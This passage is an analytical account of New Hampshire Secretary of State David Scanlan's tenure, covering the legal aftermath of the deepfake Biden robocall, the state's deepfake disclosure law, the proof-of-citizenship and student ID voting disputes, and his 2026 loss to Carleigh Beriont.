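On 10 June the defense called Scanlan as a witness and asked him how the DNC had responded to the primary. He testified that the primary exists to elect convention delegates, and that whether the national party accepts those delegates "is on them" (Litterst, *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*). He had said almost the same to reporters before the vote. His answer presented the primary as a real election with a purpose, but also confirmed that the party might ignore the result.

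The jury acquitted Kramer on every charge on 13 June, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Ramer wrote that the jurors apparently agreed with the defense, but juries do not give reasons, and these jurors could instead have believed Kramer's account of his motives.

So the prosecution only partly answered Whitehouse's question. If the legal arguments persuaded the jury, the gaps in the law are in what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. Neither gap involves AI, and a human impressionist could have used the same defense, which fits Scanlan's view of AI as a tool. A judge's ruling on either argument would have been more useful to lawmakers than a verdict, because they would have known which words to change.

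### Federal penalties and the voters' lawsuit

Kramer fared worse with the FCC, which fined him $6 million in September 2024 for breaking the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The FCC found that he had knowingly sent false caller ID information to defraud voters and cause harm. In February, soon after the calls, the agency had confirmed that existing restrictions on robocalls cover cloned voices (Fortune, 2024). But Kramer was fined for spoofing Sullivan's number, and the offense would have been the same with a human voice on the recording. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled with the agency for $1 million. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay his fine.

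The third case was a civil suit. In March 2024, the state and national League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies in federal court. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, which forbids attempts to intimidate or coerce voters; a federal law against unsolicited robocalls; and two New Hampshire statutes. One requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is behind it and who paid for it, and the other forbids misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

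Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case. It refused in March 2025, and all three companies then settled. Kramer never responded. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended judgment against him on all four claims. She explained that his acquittal did not prevent this because the civil claims rested on different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. She calculated damages of $7,500 for each of the three voters: $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law, both tripled because he had acted knowingly.

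Saint-Marc also recommended a permanent nationwide injunction that would bar Kramer from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, sending automated election calls with recordings that attribute words to someone without their consent, or disguising the origin of election calls. She rejected a broader version that would have ordered him only to obey the relevant laws, because an injunction must specify what it prohibits. According to the League of Women Voters, the district court later entered judgment on all four claims and issued a nationwide injunction.

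The League's description of the ruling as a "critical precedent" is generous, because Kramer lost by default. The court therefore took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and nobody argued the other side. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. The March 2025 decision is a better guide for future cases because the companies contested it. In it, the court held that a deepfake robocall of this kind could amount to an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

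Together, the cases support Scanlan's claim that the wrong was the deception rather than the technology. They fit less well with his view of how enforcement should be divided, because the state prosecution he had hoped would set an example failed, while a federal agency and a federal court both held Kramer responsible.

### House Bill 1596

New Hampshire's lawmakers were already working on deepfake legislation when the call went out. Representative Angela Brennan, a Democrat from Bow, was the lead sponsor of House Bill 1596. *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the bill to 3 January 2024. Sununu signed the bill on 2 August.

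The final text of the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1596-FN* (2024) forbids anyone to distribute a message within 90 days of an election if they know, or should know, that it is an AI deepfake of a candidate, election official or party. The ban does not apply if the message discloses that AI generated or manipulated it and that it depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. In a recording, the disclosure must be spoken at the beginning and the end, and every two minutes in between if the recording is longer than two minutes. The law exempts satire and parody, news reports about a deepfake, and online services that carry other people's content.

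The final bill included one change Scanlan had asked for. A March floor amendment, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-1363h to HB1596 (2024)* (2024), let only candidates sue over a deepfake. Scanlan told the Senate in April that the bill should also protect election officials, and the final version gives them the same right to seek damages or a court order. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that lawmakers listened to him.

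HB 1596 would probably have done little about the Biden call. Kramer ignored a state law that required him to say who was behind the message, so he was unlikely to add a notice that the voice was fake. A court order would have come too late, since he made and sent the call within 36 hours. The ban also might not have applied, because it covers deepfakes of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot," and Biden's name was not on the ballot. Kramer's lawyers could have made much the same argument under HB 1596 as they made at his trial. Lawmakers finished the bill a year before the verdict, so they could not have learned from it.

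HB 1596 also exempts impersonations that people perform without AI, so it would not cover the impressionist in Scanlan's testimony, although the older statute against misrepresenting the origin of a call would still apply. A companion law from the same summer, House Bill 1432, makes the fraudulent use of deepfakes a crime, according to Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024). That is a more serious deterrent than a disclosure rule. In October 2024, Scanlan called HB 1596 "a good start" but said he did not think it was the solution.

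### Talking statues and after

While the bill was going through, Scanlan's office was preparing its own response, three 90-second videos in which AI brings statues of famous New Hampshire figures to life. The videos were made with a federal election security grant and released in September 2024. Daniel Webster warns a young voter about misinformation, and the Revolutionary War general John Stark warns two tourists about phishing, or messages that trick people into clicking on harmful links. The third video is about AI-generated fakes. Franklin Pierce, the only president from New Hampshire, and the abolitionist senator John P. Hale debate each other's merits, and Pierce then congratulates viewers on recognizing that the conversation is fake. Scanlan closes the video by telling viewers not to be fooled: "After all, we made statues talk!"

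The scripts are in the New Hampshire Secretary of State's *2025 NASS IDEAS Award Nomination* (2025), which Scanlan submitted to the National Association of Secretaries of State. The advice to check a claim before sharing it is sound, but Stark's advice to look for incorrect grammar was already dated, because AI models write fluently. The nomination cites the 91 percent confidence figure as evidence of public trust. That figure measures trust in the vote count, not whether people can spot a fake.

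Scanlan also saw uses for AI. He told Watkins it could help officials reach voters in other languages. Arizona's secretary of state had shown him videos in which the Arizona official appeared to speak several languages he did not know. In the earlier interview, Scanlan said voters could use AI as a search engine and get a "very quick and accurate response" about how elections work. This was more trusting of AI than his usual advice to ask a local election official.

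By late October 2024, his office had received no further complaints about AI-generated calls or images. He appears to have said little about AI in public after that. His testimony at Kramer's trial was about the primary. In the 2026 election season he was dealing with other issues, such as a federal order on mail-in ballots that he called "problematic" in an interview (Tuohy, 2026, *NH Secretary of State says it'd be difficult to comply*).

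## Voting rules, federal demands and defeat, 2024 to 2026

Lawmakers gave Scanlan a second elected term in December 2024. His goals for the term included new ballot-counting machines and better databases. Levesque and Scanlan's voter confidence committee had both called for new machines in 2022. Many towns still used AccuVote machines, which had gone out of production years earlier.

In April 2024 the state started using a new Statewide Voter Registration System, which for the first time accurately recorded how many people registered to vote without showing citizenship papers. Those figures soon became evidence in a lawsuit against Scanlan.

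### House Bill 1569 and proof of citizenship

New Hampshire has long required people to prove citizenship when they register to vote. Until November 2024, someone without proof could sign a qualified voter affidavit, and anyone who lied on it could be prosecuted for voter fraud. House Bill 1569 ended that option and required new voters to bring a birth certificate, a passport, naturalization papers or "any other reasonable documentation" of citizenship.

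The law also abolished a second affidavit, used when someone challenged a voter's eligibility at the polls. Previously, voters who lost the challenge could swear that they were eligible and still vote. Under HB 1569, they could only appeal to the superior court, where the filing fee is $325. This change had less practical effect, since there is no evidence that anyone in New Hampshire had ever made a formal challenge.

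*New Hampshire Youth Movement v. David M. Scanlan* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire after a nine-day trial, describes how the bill became law. The court noted that the bill's sponsor, Representative Bob Lynn, did not think the state had a large problem with voter fraud. Governor Chris Sununu said the existing system worked very well, then signed the bill in September 2024. It took effect on 11 November, six days after the general election.

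The new database showed that 14,737 people used the affidavit to prove citizenship between 29 April and 10 November 2024, about one in ten of those who registered. More than 10,000 of them did so on the day of the general election. In the college town of Durham, about 2,500 people registered that day, and more than 1,000 of them signed the affidavit. Many people wait until election day to register because New Hampshire has no online registration and allows registration by mail only in special circumstances.

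The first elections under HB 1569 were the local ones of 2025. The New Hampshire Campaign for Voting Rights, a nonpartisan group, sent observers to polling places and counted the people whom officials turned away:

| 2025 elections | People turned away | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March, town | at least 49 | no citizenship documents |
| March, town | 55 more | not confirmed |
| May, town | at least 7 | not allowed to register |
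| September to November, city | at least 90 | "overwhelmingly" no citizenship documents |

That makes about 200 people, some of whom may have come back with their papers. The true total was probably higher, because the group had observers at only about 20 polling places in March, when more than 100 towns were voting. Local elections also attract few new voters, and only six people tried to register in Durham on election day that March.

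One of the people turned away was an 89-year-old former ward clerk in Manchester who had voted for more than 70 years. He had moved to another ward, and after he went home for proof of his new address, officials told him he also needed proof of citizenship. State investigators later confirmed his earlier registration and told the ward to accept it, but he did not return. Women who had changed their names had trouble because the name on their birth certificate often did not match the one they were using.

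Lawmakers eased the rules in 2025 with House Bill 464. Officials could accept an earlier New Hampshire registration as proof of citizenship, and from February 2026 they could search the state's birth, marriage and driver's license records. But about 60 percent of the state's residents were born in another state, so their birth certificates are not in those records.

### How Scanlan carried out the law

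Scanlan decided what to tell the local officials who had to apply HB 1569, and his office did this poorly. He did not write the law and could not keep the affidavit once lawmakers had abolished it.

The statute does not define "other reasonable documentation." In his first guidance, Scanlan told officials to ask whether a document made it more likely than not that the person was a citizen. Later guidance dropped that test without replacing it. His office also told officials to refuse Global Entry cards, which the federal government issues to approved travelers. It later decided that the cards were acceptable but had not corrected the guidance by the trial in early 2026. At the trial, local officials disagreed about whether an expired passport was acceptable, and Scanlan's election director said she would need legal advice before ruling on an unlisted document.

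Neither Scanlan's office nor the attorney general's tried to track how many people the law kept from registering. Scanlan's staff told officials to call the attorney general's hotline before refusing anyone, but the court found no evidence that any official had done so in 2025. Scanlan's office surveyed polling places that June to learn where officials could use the database, and about 11 percent had no internet. Only five people in the office could run statewide searches, and Scanlan acknowledged that they could not handle thousands of calls on an election day.

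His position on the law itself is less clear. He defended it in court as the state's chief election official, but he and Attorney General John Formella conceded that it would disenfranchise some eligible voters. Scanlan also agreed that it could reduce confidence in elections if large numbers of people were unable to vote. This contrasts with his argument in 2022 that none of the recent election laws had disrupted an election. It also weakens the case for HB 1569 by his own standard, since he usually supported stricter rules for the sake of voter confidence. His special committee had not recommended ending either affidavit.

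### The ruling and the appeal

On 28 May 2026 the court struck down the parts of HB 1569 that abolished the two affidavits, and it permanently barred the state from enforcing those provisions. The court did not question the requirement to prove citizenship. It treated the affidavit as one way to meet that requirement, and asked whether the state's reasons for removing it justified the burden on voters. Federal courts use this balancing test, known as Anderson-Burdick, for most disputes over election rules, and they require a stronger justification for a heavier burden.

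The state argued that the 14,737 affidavits proved only how many people had used the option, not how many needed it, since some signers surely had a passport at home. The court accepted that it could not assume every signer lacked documents, but it also had survey evidence. Michael Herron, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, estimated that between 5,433 and 31,291 eligible voters had no acceptable document, and that at least 89,934 others could not retrieve theirs within a day. The affidavit mattered even for people with documents at home, because New Hampshire has no provisional ballot that would let them vote first and bring the documents later.

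To justify this burden, the state said the law would prevent wrongful voting, raise voter confidence and save public money. The evidence for all three claims was weak. From 1998 to 2024, eight noncitizens may have cast up to 26 ballots in New Hampshire, while voters cast about 8.3 million in state and federal general elections. Poll workers had let five of the eight register without any proof of citizenship, so ending the affidavit could have stopped at most three. About 90 percent of residents already had confidence in the state's elections. As for savings, the state had paid a vendor more than $167,000 to adapt the database to House Bill 464, while investigations of noncitizen voting made up only about 2 percent of the work of the attorney general's election unit.

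Scanlan restored the affidavit the same day, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Federal judge partially blocks NH voter registration law, restores citizenship affidavit option*. He limited it to proving citizenship, explaining in a statement carried by The Lebanon Voice that people still needed documents to prove their identity, age and domicile. This reading was narrow but correct, because the court had ruled only on using the affidavit to prove citizenship.

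The attorney general's office called HB 1569 a "common-sense approach" to registration, News From The States reported. In June the office appealed and asked for a pause in the ruling before the state primary on 8 September (DeWitt, 2026, *Weeks before election, state appeals ruling striking down proof-of-citizenship voting law*). Days before the primary, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, left the ruling in force (Rivas, 2026, *Appeals court keeps block on New Hampshire voting restrictions*). The appeal continues. In November a group of Republican-led states backed New Hampshire, arguing that getting citizenship papers is "only ordinary inconvenience" (Childers, 2026, *GOP argues New Hampshire citizenship law's benefits are greater than burden*). That argument is weaker in a state where most people register on election day, though it may hold for someone who registers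 months ahead.

### House Bill 323 and student cards

In April 2026 Governor Kelly Ayotte signed House Bill 323 (HB 323), which stopped voters from using student cards as identification to get a ballot. Scanlan then sent local officials a memo telling them to refuse student cards when people register, request an absentee ballot or check in to vote. Cohen (2026) described the memo in *New Hampshire’s new election chief vows to help students vote*, published by Democracy Docket, a news site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias.

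A voting rights group sued, arguing that the law burdened young voters and that Scanlan's memo went further than HB 323 allowed. Lawmakers had banned the cards at check-in, but the plaintiffs said they had not banned them for registration, which would make that restriction Scanlan's own decision.

On 2 October a federal judge blocked part of the policy. The ruling let people use student cards to register, according to Green (2026), in *New Hampshire asks SCOTUS to block student ID voting*. It left the broader ban in place, according to Cohen (2026), in *Federal appeals court won’t fully block student IDs for voting*. So the judge blocked roughly the part of Scanlan's memo that the plaintiffs said went beyond the statute. On 14 October the First Circuit refused to suspend the ruling, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Erikson (2026), *Statement Of Plaintiff’s Counsel On First Circuit’s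 Denial Of Stay*.

The state went to the US Supreme Court, which sided with it on 22 October, twelve days before the election. The unsigned order paused the judge's ruling while the appeal continues, and only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, according to Henderson (2026) in *Student ID Voting*. Officials could therefore refuse student cards for both registering and getting a ballot in November, Phillips (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court says New Hampshire can reject student IDs*.

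In *Supreme Court says New Hampshire can limit use of student IDs*, Fritze (2026) reports that the justices agreed with the state that the lower court had acted too close to election day. They did not decide whether HB 323 is constitutional or whether Scanlan's memo went too far, so Cohen's statement that the Court had "upheld" the ban overstates the order.

### The Justice Department and the voter roll

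Scanlan was less accommodating toward the Trump administration. In 2025 the US Justice Department asked states for their unredacted voter rolls, which contain personal details that the public versions leave out. Scanlan refused that July, one of the first Republican election chiefs to do so, according to Cohen.

He refused mainly on legal grounds, telling the department that it had no authority to obtain the data. He also wrote that answering some of the questions sent with the request would "pose cybersecurity risk" because the answers could expose the state's election systems. Cohen adds that Scanlan doubted whether the administration could protect sensitive voter data. A state could leave questions about its systems unanswered and still hand over the roll, so the refusal to release voters' personal details depends mainly on the legal argument.

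The department sued New Hampshire, 29 other states and Washington, D.C. It lost in the district court in New Hampshire and in every other district court that ruled, and it appealed the New Hampshire decision to the First Circuit. The state asked the appeals court to dismiss the case quickly, arguing that it raised no substantial question. The court declined in September 2026 (Cohen, 2026, *Appeals court rejects New Hampshire’s bid*), so the appeal continues. That refusal is little indication of who will win, and the department's losses in the district courts favor Scanlan.

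### The contest of 2026

Democrats won control of both chambers in the election of 3 November 2026, and three of them soon entered the race for Scanlan's job. Carleigh Beriont chaired the select board in the seaside town of Hampton and had run for Congress earlier in the year. James Butler, a former adviser to US Senator Maggie Hassan, worked for the electric utility Eversource. Patrick Long was a state representative from Manchester. Rogers (2026) reports in *Secretary Scanlan seeks reelection amid new Democrat majority* that all three said the office should do more to strengthen voting rights, and that some Democrats also saw the job as a way for a rising politician to become known.

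At a State House news conference on 17 November, Scanlan called himself "a proven quantity" and said he had run the office in a nonpartisan way, with solid elections and few problems. He said the alternative was to "pick a partisan." A week later Beriont won a straw poll and became the Democrats' agreed candidate (Tracy, *Beriont of Hampton Confirmed She’s Democrats’ Consensus Candidate for Secretary of State*, 2026). Scanlan then argued that she was not ready for the office's wide range of duties (WFEA, *Candidates for Secretary of State gearing up for Wednesday’s election*, 2026). This was a reasonable point, since elections are only part of the job, but Democrats were choosing mainly on election policy.

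Scanlan's claim to be nonpartisan drew the sharpest criticism. Booth (2026), in *NH Secretary of State Scanlan claims he’s nonpartisan. His record disagrees*, argued that Republicans were openly campaigning to keep him and that his record on voting matched theirs. The campaigning proves little, since Republicans had reason to prefer a Republican incumbent to a Democrat however he had run the office. The argument from his record is stronger on state law than on federal matters. He had defended HB 1569 and read HB 323 broadly, but he had also refused to give the voter roll to a Republican Justice Department when handing it over would have been easier.

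Richard Winger, who publishes *Ballot Access News*, complained instead that both Gardner and Scanlan were hostile to minor parties. Scanlan's defense of his nonpartisanship did not address this complaint, because an official can treat Republicans and Democrats evenly and still favor them over everyone else. His pride in how easily anyone can enter the presidential primary did not address it either, since minor parties mostly need a place on the general election ballot.

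On 2 December, lawmakers chose Beriont by 246 votes to 154. Matherly reported that she had argued the Democratic victories called for a new direction. Rogers and Barrick (2026), in *Carleigh Beriont chosen as NH secretary of state*, described her campaign as a pledge to expand access to the ballot. She will be the first woman in the post.

Many Democrats voted for Scanlan anyway. By Rogers's count, the party had won 15 of the 24 Senate seats and more than 290 of the 400 House seats, so there were at least 306 Democrats and at most 118 other members. Even if all 118 voted for Scanlan, he needed 36 Democrats to reach 154. He needed more if any Republicans were absent or voted for Beriont.

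Scanlan had won in 2022 with the help of a little more than 20 Democrats. His support among Democrats had not collapsed, and may have grown, but there were now far fewer Republicans. With 400 votes cast, he needed 201, including at least 83 from Democrats, more than a quarter of the party's members. The November election probably contributed more to his defeat than anything he said or did afterward.

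After the vote, Beriont said she wanted to serve Republicans as well as Democrats (Fisher, 2026, *Beriont takes Secretary of State job, beating Scanlan*). She also pointed out that only 7 percent of the state's 18-year-olds had been registered that spring. Many people in New Hampshire register on election day, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds, but election-day registration is also why the rules on documents matter so much to new voters.

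Only lawmakers can repeal HB 1569 or HB 323, but Beriont can rewrite the guidance on citizenship documents and withdraw the part of Scanlan's memo that covers registration. She also inherits his lawsuits. Because the plaintiffs in the HB 1569 case sued Scanlan in his official capacity, she replaces him as a defendant, and the state's appeal will go forward in her name, although she campaigned for wider access to the ballot.
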